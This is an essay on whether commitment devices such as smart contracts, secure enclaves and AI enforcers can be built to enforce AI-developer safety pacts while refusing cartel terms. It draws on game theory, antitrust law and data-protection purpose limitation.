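# Commitment devices that can enforce safety terms but not market terms

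## How one commitment device can serve a safety pact or a cartel

A commitment device is anything that prevents someone from breaking a promise, or leaves them worse off if they do, so that others can rely on the promise. For example, a shop that offers a money-back guarantee makes it expensive for itself to sell bad kettles, so a customer who knows nothing about kettles can buy one with some confidence. In modern economics, the idea that people can gain by limiting their own options goes back to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

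Rival AI developers could use a commitment device to enforce a safety pact. Suppose two of them would each gladly spend three more months testing their next model if the other did too. Neither can see what the other is doing, and either could announce a delay without meaning it. If a device took a large sum of money from whichever firm released early, each could wait without worrying that the other would release first. But the two firms could use the same device to enforce a promise to keep their prices high, and it would work just as well.

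A *safety term* is a clause meant to reduce the risk of harm from AI, such as a release delay or a capability limit (an agreed ceiling on a model's abilities or on how fast they may grow). A *market term* is a clause that fixes prices, restricts output, or divides customers or territories among competitors.

### The machinery

A *smart contract* is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreement automatically when set conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single one can rewrite it unnoticed. Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, uses the computer scientist Nick Szabo's 1994 definition of a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". In flight insurance, for example, the insurer locks up 200 euros, and the program pays the traveller if the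 plane lands more than three hours late. The traveller doesn't need to file a claim, and the insurer can't refuse to pay.

The program cannot observe landings itself, though. It depends on an *oracle*, a source that supplies a smart contract with facts about the outside world, which here is a feed of landing times. If the feed is wrong, the contract pays the wrong person just as promptly. A commitment can therefore be entirely credible and still rest on false inputs. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by people who work for blockchain organisations, draws this lesson from blockchain trading, where millions to billions of dollars are already at stake.

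A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a chip. It runs code that the chip's owner cannot alter, and it can prove to others which code it ran. Two laboratories that want to compare test scores without revealing them could each send a score to an enclave, which would report only whether either score exceeds an agreed ceiling.

An *AI enforcer* is an AI system that interprets an agreement, checks compliance or imposes the penalty. Ordinary code can compare two numbers, but it cannot apply a clause that requires "adequate" testing before release. An AI enforcer could read that clause and the laboratory's test reports, decide whether the testing was adequate, and return or keep the laboratory's deposit accordingly.

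### One game, two promises

Suppose two firms, A and B, have made each other a promise that each can keep or break. In an AI race, the promise is to hold back a new model until the safety tests are finished, and a firm breaks it by releasing early and taking the customers. In a cartel, the promise is to charge an agreed high price, and a firm breaks it by undercutting. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their order affects the firms' choices.

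| What the firms do | Firm A | Firm B | The public, if the promise is a release delay | Buyers, if the promise is a high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 3 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| A keeps it, B breaks it | 0 | 5 | −6 | −4 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 5 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Both break it | 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 |

The firms' columns alone form a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the promise, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. So A does better to break the promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

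Suppose a smart contract holds a deposit from each firm and confiscates an amount F from any firm that breaks the promise. A firm that breaks it then gets 5 − F if its partner keeps the promise and 1 − F if its partner doesn't, so with any F above 2, keeping the promise is better in both cases. In general, F has to exceed both what a firm gains by breaking the promise when its partner keeps it and what it saves by breaking the promise when its partner does too. Both firms would sign, since the contract raises each firm's payoff from 1 to 3, and if it works, neither ever pays the penalty.

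That argument applies whatever the promise is about, and so does most of the code. The rule "If the oracle reports a figure above the agreed limit, keep the deposit" is complete whether the figure is a score on a test of dangerous abilities or the number of subscriptions sold in Germany.

The difference is in the outsiders' columns. When both firms keep the promise instead of breaking it, the public gains 10 in the race, while buyers lose 6 in the cartel. The buyers' loss exceeds the two sellers' combined gain of 4 because some people stop buying the product at the higher price.

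These columns simplify real cases. A safety pact also harms buyers, who have to wait longer for the product, so the public's 10 has to be a net figure. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit that alleges this kind of harm to paying subscribers. Some AI races may also not be prisoner's dilemmas. A developer that fears a disaster may value an early release at much less than 5. Such a firm mostly needs reassurance about its rival, and a penalty on its own conduct adds little.

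### What commitment power buys, and for whom

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that players can achieve a great deal with devices like this. For any game with two players and finitely many moves, there is a set of devices with which the players can sustain, as an equilibrium, any outcome that is feasible and individually rational. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing its choice alone. An outcome is feasible if some combination of moves produces it, including a lottery that the players run jointly. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure for itself when the other did its worst. In the table above, that minimum is 1, since a firm that breaks its promise never gets less.

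The devices are voluntary, so either player may decline them all and play the original game. Each device responds to the other player's device, never to the move that device makes. Kalai and colleagues show why with an example in which two retailers each advertise a price of $500 in the newspaper and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

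In the proof, each player submits a plan (a lottery over pairs of moves), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two plans match, the mechanism adds the numbers, drops the whole part of the sum, and uses the remaining fraction to draw a pair of moves from the shared plan. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other picks its number at random. If the plans differ, both players make their fallback moves, which each has chosen to hold the other down to the floor. A player who submits a different plan therefore earns the floor at best.

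The same technique works for more than two players if the players who punish a deviator can coordinate. A later paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, proves a similar theorem for players who start with private information, by adding devices that let them reveal it conditionally.

This helps the players cooperate, but the theorem covers only their payoffs. Price competition between retailers is one of Kalai and colleagues' own examples, and they cite earlier work in which a promise to match any competitor's price makes the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. In that setting, "efficient" means efficient for the sellers. The payoff floor also protects only the players. Buyers have no device and can't threaten anything, so the theorem doesn't limit how much they lose. Stronger devices let their holders sustain more agreements, and the holders choose among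 them based on their own payoffs. The public gains when its interests align with theirs, as with a sensible safety pact, but there is no general reason why they should align.

The holders do not necessarily share the gains among themselves, either. In the table, a joint lottery in which only B breaks the promise two times out of three, and both keep it otherwise, gives A exactly its floor of 1 and B about 4.3. The theorem allows that outcome as well as 3 each. Sun and colleagues regard this as a practical danger. In some experiments with learning agents, the agent that proposed the contract kept nearly all of the surplus. On blockchains, the operators who order other people's transactions can profit by inserting their own just before or after.

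The theorem covers which agreements players can sustain, but not which one they would settle on. Kalai and colleagues think both parties would usually need ordinary talk to arrive at the same contract. They also briefly remark that it may be desirable to deliberately build a more limited set of devices that supports only efficient outcomes, or only "fair" ones. This is the closest the theory comes to a device with limits on its use, but "fair" here means fair between the players. A device that could serve safety pacts but not cartels would need a restriction that takes account of people outside the game.

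### Cartels that enforce themselves

Cartel members cannot sue one another for undercutting the agreed price, so they watch each other and quarrel. According to Schrepel, about half of all cartels collapse from internal conflict. He argues that smart contracts enforce the agreement in place of a court.

He describes several imagined cartels. In one, five companies divide a market between them and set up smart contracts to ensure that none sells in another's territory. In a second, five companies have their selling prices uploaded automatically, so that every member sees every price. In a third, four companies each pay ten tokens into a common pot. A smart contract returns the tokens according to how each member behaves, and makes any member that cheats pay in enough extra to cover the damage. This extra payment implements the penalty F from the payoff table. It falls only on the cheat, whereas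 a price war, the older punishment, hurts every member of the cartel.

Schrepel uses the term "visibility effect" for cartel members' ability to monitor one another more closely, which makes them trust the arrangement more. The "opacity effect" makes the cartel harder for outsiders to see, because users of a public blockchain appear under pseudonyms and outsiders may not even know that a private one exists. A safety pact would need the visibility just as much as a cartel does but would have less need of the opacity, although AI developers do have trade secrets to protect.

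The opacity matters because competition authorities rely heavily on leniency programmes to catch cartels. These programmes reduce or cancel the fine of a member that confesses and brings evidence. Schrepel quotes OECD figures showing that authorities uncover between 45 and 55 per cent of cartel cases through leniency applications in countries such as Canada and Germany, and up to 80 per cent in the European Union. In the same figures, over 90 per cent of the US Justice Department's penalties involve investigations that leniency applicants assisted. A member that trusts its partners and doubts that anyone will find them has little reason to confess. On a private blockchain that shows each member only part of the record, it may also lack the evidence it needs to obtain immunity. Schrepel therefore expects fewer leniency applications.

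Schrepel also expects cartels to become more common and more profitable, but not necessarily longer-lived. A fixed program adapts poorly to a changing market, and a contract with a built-in exit can end a cartel abruptly. These are predictions from hypothetical cases, on a subject he described in 2019 as "a field that has yet to be explored". His scenarios establish that the mechanism is available but don't show that firms use it.

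### More competition and more collusion from the same ledger

Cong and He (2017) model part of this formally in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* and reach a more mixed conclusion. In their model, two established sellers, whom every buyer trusts, face a possible entrant who may be honest or a fraud. In each period, buyers arrive with some probability, compare prices, choose a seller and leave for good. Each seller sees only its own customers.

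Without a blockchain, payment cannot depend on whether the seller delivers. An honest newcomer cannot prove that it is honest, so it stays out. The two established sellers may try to collude, but a seller that makes no sales cannot tell whether no buyers came that day or its partner secretly undercut it. To deter cheating, it has to start a price war in either case, and the needless price wars destroy much of the profit from colluding.

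A smart contract can tie payment to delivery. An honest new seller can offer to charge only if delivery succeeds and to pay the buyer a tiny sum if it fails. A fraud, who never delivers, could only lose money by copying that offer. So the honest seller enters the market, and buyers have more choice. But a blockchain checks whether a delivery took place by contacting many record-keepers, and in the model these include the sellers. A seller who made no sales can now tell whether there were no buyers or a rival took them by cheating on a collusive agreement. Colluding sellers then start price wars only when someone has cheated, which makes collusion easier to sustain.

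A simple case gives a feel for the size of the effect. Let two identical sellers split the customers equally at the collusive price, and let any suspicion of cheating start a permanent price war. Write λ for the probability that buyers turn up in a period, and δ for the sellers' patience, meaning the value today of a dollar of profit next period. Cong and He's condition for stable collusion then reduces to

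- λδ / (1 − λδ) ≥ 1 without the shared record,
- λδ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 with it.

If buyers come in half of all periods (λ = 0.5), collusion without the record requires δ to be at least 1, which no seller that discounts the future can meet. With the record, δ need only be at least two thirds, so the two sellers can collude if they are moderately patient, even if they never discuss it.

Sellers can also collude outright by signing a smart contract under which no seller may ever serve all the buyers. If one does, the contract transfers that seller's whole profit to the others. With that penalty, collusion no longer depends on the sellers' patience, and the contract can support potentially any collusion. Cong and He spend little time on this version because they think it is easy to detect and easy for the law to forbid. Schrepel's opacity effect casts doubt on how easy it is to detect, at least on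 private blockchains.

Their overall result is that the blockchain widens the range of possible outcomes. If sellers are patient enough, buyers may end up better or worse off than before. In the outcome that suits the sellers best, the newcomer enters and then joins the cartel. Total welfare rises because the best seller serves the customers, but buyers do worse than they would in any outcome without the blockchain.

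Cong and He's remedies control who can see which information. A regulator could run its own node on the blockchain, with access to encrypted records. Or the rules could separate the record-keepers from the users, so that sellers can sign contracts with buyers without learning how much business the whole market is doing. Cong and He concede that the people best qualified to verify a transaction often work in the same industry. The separation also has to be strict. If each transaction had only a 1 per cent chance of reaching a given seller for verification, then over 500 transactions that seller would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding out that buyers had come.

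This remedy is encouraging for a safety pact, because the device needs to establish whether a laboratory complied, and its rivals may not need the underlying figures. But it does not stop firms from openly writing a market term into the contract.

### The line that antitrust law draws

American courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. Agreements to fix prices, rig bids, restrict output, or divide up customers or territories are illegal in themselves, or *per se*. The plaintiff has to prove that the firms made the agreement, and the firms can't defend it by arguing that their prices were reasonable or their motives good. Lawyers call such an agreement a "naked restraint" when its only purpose is to suppress competition. Courts judge most other agreements, such as shared technical standards, case by case under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the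 benefits to competition. Market terms are illegal per se almost by definition. Safety terms look like candidates for the rule of reason, but a pact to delay releases is, on its face, a pact to restrict output, and a lower risk of catastrophe is not obviously a benefit *to competition*. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts polled for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thought that existing law could cope if officials gave some guidance. One of them objected that a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers arguably forbids courts to weigh safety gains against competitive harm at all. Another recalled a long history of industries passing off anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

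### The design question

Courts decide whether an agreement is a safety pact or a cartel after the fact, with witnesses and years to do it. The design question is whether engineers can do some of this sorting in advance by building a *purpose-limited device*, a commitment device that can enforce safety terms but not market terms. The question became practical in late 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a common measure of progress on which OpenAI and its rivals could base shared safety standards. Within two weeks, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Developers have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, but the government's response, reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that they may have to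 settle for something narrower.

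## Limiting use by purpose: what data protection has tried

For about fifty years, legislators have tried to let organisations hold information for one purpose without letting them use it for others. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) cites the US Privacy Act of 1974 as an early example. The act lets people stop a federal agency from reusing their records for a new purpose without their consent. European lawyers call this kind of rule *purpose limitation*.

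Data protection faces a problem similar to that of the commitment device, since data collected for one purpose can be used for another. A list of home addresses is as useful to a debt collector as to a parcel service. When an organisation gradually uses a system for purposes other than the approved ones, critics call it *function creep*. This could also happen to a device built for safety pacts, and data protection offers the longest record of attempts to prevent it.

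### The rule and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars it from processing them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national privacy regulators, analysed the same rule in an older directive. It called the two halves *purpose specification* and *compatible use*, and noted that a different purpose may still be compatible with the original one.

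Article 6(4) sets out what an organisation must consider when it wants to reuse data:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one,
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned,
- how sensitive the data are,
- what the new use could do to those people,
- safeguards such as encryption.

*Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes this as a case-by-case assessment that requires a clear understanding of what people expected. A pharmacy that used its customers' delivery addresses to plan van routes would probably pass. If it offered those addresses and the customers' prescriptions to a life insurer, it would almost certainly fail. The pharmacy makes this assessment itself, and a regulator may never review it. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* adds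 that Article 6(4) only tests compatibility and doesn't by itself make the new use lawful.

An organisation can skip the compatibility test if people consent to the new purpose, or if the new use is authorised by a law that is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as criminal investigation. Research, archiving and statistics count as compatible as long as the organisation applies suitable safeguards. Britain has moved further towards fixed categories. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the British regulator, refers to an annex of purposes that count as compatible.

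One of critics' two standard complaints about the rule is that organisations state their purposes so vaguely that almost any later use fits. Hogan Lovells' *Article 29 Working Party gives new guidance* lists phrases that regulators considered usually too vague without more detail, including "marketing purposes", "IT security purposes" and "future research". "AI safety purposes" would be just as vague, since two laboratories could describe most of their dealings with each other that way.

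The other complaint is that outsiders rarely see reuse happen. A customer sees the form where she types her address, but not what the company does with it two years later. Funta and Kohlenz observe in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect sales data to train machine learning models, yet often want to reuse the data for predictive analysis. Machine learning also makes it harder to specify a purpose in advance because, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes, its whole point is to find patterns that nobody anticipated. Many enthusiasts for big data have therefore called purpose limitation outdated, but the GDPR keeps it.

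Current reform proposals also keep purpose limitation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would keep the ban on incompatible reuse but treat research, archiving and statistics as compatible regardless of the Article 6(4) test. The member states agreed their own position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to allow some use of sensitive data for AI training, with new safeguards, and to clarify the legal ground for training on personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sees this as weakening data protection. The changes White reports would make it easier to reuse data for AI training, but none would repeal purpose limitation. The final text still depends on negotiations with the European Parliament.

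### Purposes as labels

Computer scientists have tried to build the rule into databases. Agrawal and colleagues named their design after the Hippocratic Oath and illustrated it with an imaginary online bookseller called Mississippi. Each customer record carries a list of the purposes that the customer agreed to. Alice agreed only to the purchase, while Bob also agreed to book recommendations. Every query has to carry a purpose as well, and the software checks it three times:

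1. Before the query runs, the software checks that this employee or program may use this purpose, and that the purpose covers the requested fields.
2. While it runs, it hides the records of customers who did not agree to the purpose, so a query for recommendations returns Bob's books but not Alice's.
3. Afterwards, it compares the query with past queries for the same purpose and flags unusual ones.

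Suppose that Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, labels a query "purchase" and asks for credit card numbers. The software refuses, because only the billing program may read them for that purpose. Mallory then asks for every customer's email address. Customer service routinely reads email addresses, so this query passes the first two checks. Only the comparison with past behaviour catches it, because customer service normally reads fewer than 1,000 records a day, all for unfulfilled orders. A thief could stay under that number by taking fewer records each day.

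Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, organise purposes into a tree. "Marketing", for example, sits above "third-party marketing", which sits above "third-party email". Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it, and a prohibition always wins:

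permitted = (allowed and below) − (prohibited, below and above)

If a customer allows every use except third-party marketing, the database refuses a query labelled simply "marketing", because that label includes the prohibited use. A contract language for safety pacts could use the same rule. If it prohibited terms about prices, it would also have to refuse any broader type of term that could include them, such as "commercial conduct".

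However, the tree does not show whether a label is true. Byun and Li consider three ways to find out why someone wants data. The system can ask the user, which "requires complete trust on the users". It can attach a purpose to each program, which works for a simple program but not for one that does several jobs. Or it can infer the purpose from the person's role, the time of day and the data requested, which is hard to do accurately. They choose to have the system ask, and then check whether someone in that role may have that purpose. For example, the system could accept the label "service update" only between nine and five and only from the marketing staff who send such updates, although those staff could still lie about why they want the data.

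*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) identifies the lack of semantics for purposes as one of the most serious problems in this field. Systems usually treat a purpose as a name without a defined meaning. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks audit logs against privacy policies. It verifies some conditions automatically, such as those about timing, and leaves those about purposes and beliefs for someone to check by other means.

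### What makes an action "for" a purpose

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, tried to supply the missing definition of "purpose". They proposed that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

Their main example is a hospital physician who sends a patient's record to a private practice he owns, which analyses X-rays. The American medical privacy rule allows him to do this for treatment, but he also earns money from it. A hospital auditor has a log of what he did and wants to know why he did it.

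The auditor models the physician's situation as a Markov decision process. This is a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward r for each action in each state. Here the reward measures how well the action serves one purpose. A strategy σ assigns an action to every state q. Its value is the reward now plus the expected value of what follows, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

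V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ · Σ P(q′ | q, σ(q)) · V(σ, q′)

The auditor then finds the strategies with the highest value for treatment and removes any that contain redundant steps. If no remaining strategy could have produced the recorded behaviour, the physician was not acting for treatment.

In the example, a diagnosis is worth 12. Nine times out of ten, the X-ray is clear enough for the physician to make a diagnosis straight away. Otherwise he has to send the image to his practice, whose test succeeds 80 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an immediate diagnosis from a clear X-ray is worth 12γ, or 10.8. Sending the image off first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces its value to 12γ², or 9.7. A physician who plans only for treatment therefore never sends off a clear X-ray, so if the log shows that he did, the auditor can conclude that he was not planning only for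 treatment.

If the X-ray was unclear and the physician sent it off, the log is consistent with a plan for treatment. But a physician who cared only about his fees would have sent it too, so the auditor can't tell the two apart. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that proving compliance is "practically impossible".

An auditor can therefore sometimes prove that someone broke an "only for this purpose" rule but can't prove that they kept it. With a "not for that purpose" rule, the auditor can sometimes prove that someone kept it but can't prove that they broke it. The table applies this to a release delay that two AI developers have agreed on.

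| What the developers did | Which plans it fits | "Only for safety" | "Not for market gain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release, and cut the prices of their existing models | Safety | No breach shown | Kept |
| Delayed release while the tests were still running | Safety and market gain | No breach shown | Undecided |
| Continued to delay after every test had come back clean | Market gain | Broken | Suspicious, but not proved |

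The middle row is likely to be the most common and the hardest. Software that enforces a contract receives records of actions and data but not of purposes, so it has to infer the purpose using a model that someone else has supplied. Doctors broadly agree on what such a model should contain for X-rays, but nobody can yet say how much risk a fourth month of testing removes from a new AI system. If the model assigns a high value to extra testing, almost any delay fits a safety plan and the auditor catches no one, but if it assigns a low value, the auditor will accuse cautious laboratories of running a cartel. Tschantz and colleagues also point out that people seldom find the best plan, so a test that requires one will flag honest people who planned badly.

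Most firms will also have more than one purpose at a time. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a traveller from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He would have driven to either one alone, but he flies to both because he doesn't have time to drive to both. An auditor could ask whether he would have flown to New York without the lecture. He wouldn't have, so by that test the lecture is one of the purposes of his flight to New York. That seems wrong, and Tschantz and colleagues admit that their theory doesn't resolve the case. A developer that delays a release both because it fears an accident and because it enjoys the higher prices raises the same difficulty, and so would an American antitrust exemption that depended on a firm's "exclusive purpose".

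Tschantz and colleagues think the undecided cases matter less than they seem to. If the physician did exactly what a physician planning for treatment would have done, the patient received proper care, whatever his motives. The same would be true of a release delay only if it was no longer than safety required, in which case buyers were no worse off than under a sincere safety pact. That makes it less important to know the firms' motives and much more important to set the length of the delay by a method they do not control.

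They therefore suggest that purpose may work better as a guide for people writing specific rules than as something for an auditor to test directly. A hospital can forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. Either rule blocks some good referrals, but an auditor can check it without knowing why a physician made a referral. This suggests that people should consider purposes when they choose which types of term a commitment device permits. The device would then only have to check whether a term belongs to one of those types.

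### Police and contact tracing

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments promised to use contact tracing data only against the disease. Their systems differed in design, so their experience allows a rough comparison of how well promises and system design limit how data is used.

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020. Phones near each other exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth and stored them. A user who tested positive uploaded the stored codes, and the health ministry, which held the keys, could turn them into names and phone numbers. The government had said that it would use the data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand information for investigations. Another minister said the next day that the police had already used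 this power once, in a murder case, and that he had not been thinking of the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his earlier assurance. By then, nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined the programme. In February, Parliament passed a law that still allowed police use, but only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping.

The German app Luca recorded guests' visits to restaurants and other venues. It encrypted each visit twice, so the venue and the local health office had to cooperate to read it. German infection law forbade using the data for anything except contact tracing. In November 2021, a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. According to Luca's developers, the health office entered a simulated infection and the venue agreed to release its data. The police obtained the details of 21 guests and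 contacted them. When a broadcaster reported this in January 2022, the public prosecutor admitted there had been no legal basis for using the data and apologised, and the state's data protection commissioner opened an investigation. Several German states ended their contracts with Luca in the following months.

In Singapore, the promise failed because an older law overrode it. In Mainz, the law was clear and the encryption worked, but the people who held the two keys cooperated and gave the software a false input. A smart contract fails in the same way when its oracle supplies false data.

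Decentralised systems avoided both problems by collecting much less. In April 2020, a group of mostly European researchers published a design called DP-3T, and Apple and Google built a similar system into their phones. Each phone generates random keys and uses them to broadcast codes that change every few minutes. Nearby phones store the codes they receive. A user who tests positive uploads her own keys, not the codes of the people she met. Every other phone downloads the published keys, works out the codes they would have produced, and checks them against the codes it has stored. The central server never holds a record of who met whom, so the police cannot demand one from it, though they can still seize a phone.

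Because of this protection, health authorities could not use the system to study how infections spread through networks of contacts. It also gave Apple and Google a great deal of control. In April 2021, they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to upload the list of venues they had visited. The companies' rules forbade apps on their system from collecting location data. They were defending privacy against a government, but the design did not guarantee that they always would.

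These are only a few cases, and a legal limit doesn't always fail. In May 2020, Australia made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use data from COVIDSafe, its centralised app, for almost anything except contact tracing. No case like Singapore's became known there. The difference may be that the Australian parliament overrode ordinary police powers at the beginning, when few people had a reason to want the data.

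Timing may also matter because current practice can shape what people think a rule or an object is for. In four studies reported in *Purposes in law and in life*, it influenced people's answers more than the original intention did. If that holds outside the laboratory, function creep can make a new use seem legitimate. Once firms have used a safety device to coordinate their product launches for a few years, people may come to believe that this is what the device is for.

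### Purpose limits on trained models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, want to extend purpose limitation from personal data to AI models. In the kind of case that worries them, patients let a hospital use their records for clinical research. The researchers anonymise the records, which takes them outside the GDPR, and train a model on them. Someone then uses the model to estimate insurance risks or screen job applicants. The model no longer needs the patients' data, and most of the people it harms were not in the study.

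The proposal would require whoever trains a model to state its purpose and restrict its use to that purpose. University of Oxford's *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, a summary of a talk on the proposal, applies the same principle to training datasets. The EU's AI Act already attaches some consequences to a change of purpose. For example, a company that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of its provider, which makes the new use more burdensome but doesn't forbid it.

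A purpose-limited commitment device is closer to this proposal than to the GDPR, because the device and the proposal both limit what people may do with a machine. The proposal addresses harm to society at large, such as discrimination and the loss of public trust, as well as harm to the people in the data. The machine likewise affects an overcharged buyer even though it holds no information about them.

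The proposal still has the problem of vagueness. A model that reads X-rays has a natural purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model could truthfully state its purpose as "answering questions". Letting developers write the purpose themselves also doesn't provide much of the democratic control over where society uses AI capabilities that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argued for in an earlier paper. Rival AI developers would have the same freedom to set their own limits if they wrote the list of permitted terms for their commitment device.

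### Where the analogy breaks down

Data protection limits what an organisation does with information about identifiable people, who have an interest in the limit and some power to defend it. The GDPR lets them ask an organisation what data it holds about them, complain to a regulator and claim compensation. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest sending customers a log of every query that reads their data. If someone stole a million email addresses, the theft could then come to light if only a few customers asked why theirs had been read long after their last order.

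Buyers who pay a cartel price have no such log, since the device holds no record that names them. They also can't see the lower price they would have paid under competition. Their losses may be large in total but small for each buyer, so few would investigate even if they could.

The parties' incentives are a more serious difference. Most of the database designs are meant for an organisation that wants to obey the rule and has to guard against a few dishonest employees. Mississippi has a privacy officer, Trent, who writes the policy and reads the alerts. A cartel has nobody in that role. Each firm would like the other to keep its safety promises, so both have a reason to maintain the device and check each other's figures. But neither has a reason to report a price agreement that benefits both, so their checks on each other do nothing to keep market terms out.

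The Mainz case shows that splitting a key between two parties protects against either acting alone, but not against both acting together. If two AI developers jointly controlled the device's code, inputs and list of permitted terms, requiring both to sign any change would not protect buyers. At least one signature would have to come from someone who gains nothing from a cartel.

In other respects, the device has an easier task than a hospital database. A hospital handles thousands of requests a day, and a wrong refusal can kill a patient, so some hospitals let physicians open any record and investigate the access afterwards. AI developers might sign a few dozen terms a year. Human reviewers could read each one before it took effect and refuse the doubtful ones. Slow or overcautious reviewers could delay an urgent safety measure, but they would usually need only days.

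A contract also has to be written down before a machine can enforce it, so a reviewer can read a term such as "neither party may charge less than $20 a month" in advance. The auditor, by contrast, had to infer the physician's purpose from what he did. The purpose of a term such as "neither party may release a model before June" is still uncertain, but the reviewer knows exactly what the device would enforce.

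Some methods for catching data thieves could also be used to test commitment devices. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an outside company could plant invented customers in Mississippi's database, each with a working email address. An advertisement sent to one of those addresses would reveal that someone had leaked the list. A competition authority could similarly submit disguised price terms to a commitment device and see whether it refused them, without waiting for a buyer to notice a problem.

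## Deciding which terms the device may enforce

Before anyone can build a purpose-limited device, someone has to write its *permitted-terms list*, the closed list of clause types it will enforce. The device won't enforce anything else, so firms can't get a price agreement through by giving it a name that nobody thought to ban. The list is hard to write because many of the clauses people propose for AI safety also restrain competition.

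Two questions help separate safety terms from market terms. Would the firms still profit from the clause if everyone knew that the models were harmless? Would anyone still want the clause if the firms gave their models away and had no profits to protect? For a price floor, the answers are yes and no, so it is a market term. For a required safety test, they are no and yes, so it is a safety term. For some clauses, both answers are yes.

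| Clause | Kind | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm must run an agreed safety test before release | Safety | It sets a minimum, and a firm that passes can sell as it likes |
| Each firm must report accidents and near misses to the others | Safety | The reports cover failures, and leave out prices and sales plans |
| Each firm must spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research | Safety, if the share is small | A large share would leave too little for customers |
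| No firm may release a new model before an agreed date | Both | The delay allows testing and also keeps a rival product off the market |
| No firm may build a model above an agreed level of ability | Both | Ability can be a hazard, but it is also what buyers pay for |
| No firm may train a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power | Both | It slows research, but firms can still sell their existing models freely |
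| No firm may use AI above an agreed level of ability to automate its own research | Both | It slows research, including research on better products |
| No firm may use more than an agreed amount of computing power to serve users | Both | One number limits both the running copies of a model and the quantity sold |
| No firm may charge less than an agreed price | Market | It protects revenue and leaves the models as they were |
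| Firm A serves hospitals and firm B serves banks | Market | It takes away the buyers' choice of seller |

A promise about prices is a market term even if its purpose is to fund safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, imagines laboratories that promise not to undercut each other so that they can all afford safety research. American courts could still treat the promise as illegal price fixing. It is also an indirect way to fund research, because the firms could spend the extra revenue on something else. A clause that requires the research itself works better and doesn't restrict prices.

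Safety terms can also go wrong. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the law to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Firms could adopt similar tests by contract. But a pass mark that no new model could reach would amount to a ban on new models. And if rivals graded each other's models, each would have a reason to fail the other's. The list therefore has to specify who sets the pass mark and who grades the tests.

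The five mixed clauses include much of what a safety pact is for. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Leaving out all five clauses would be simplest, but it is better to ask whether each can be rewritten so that firms gain little from overusing it.

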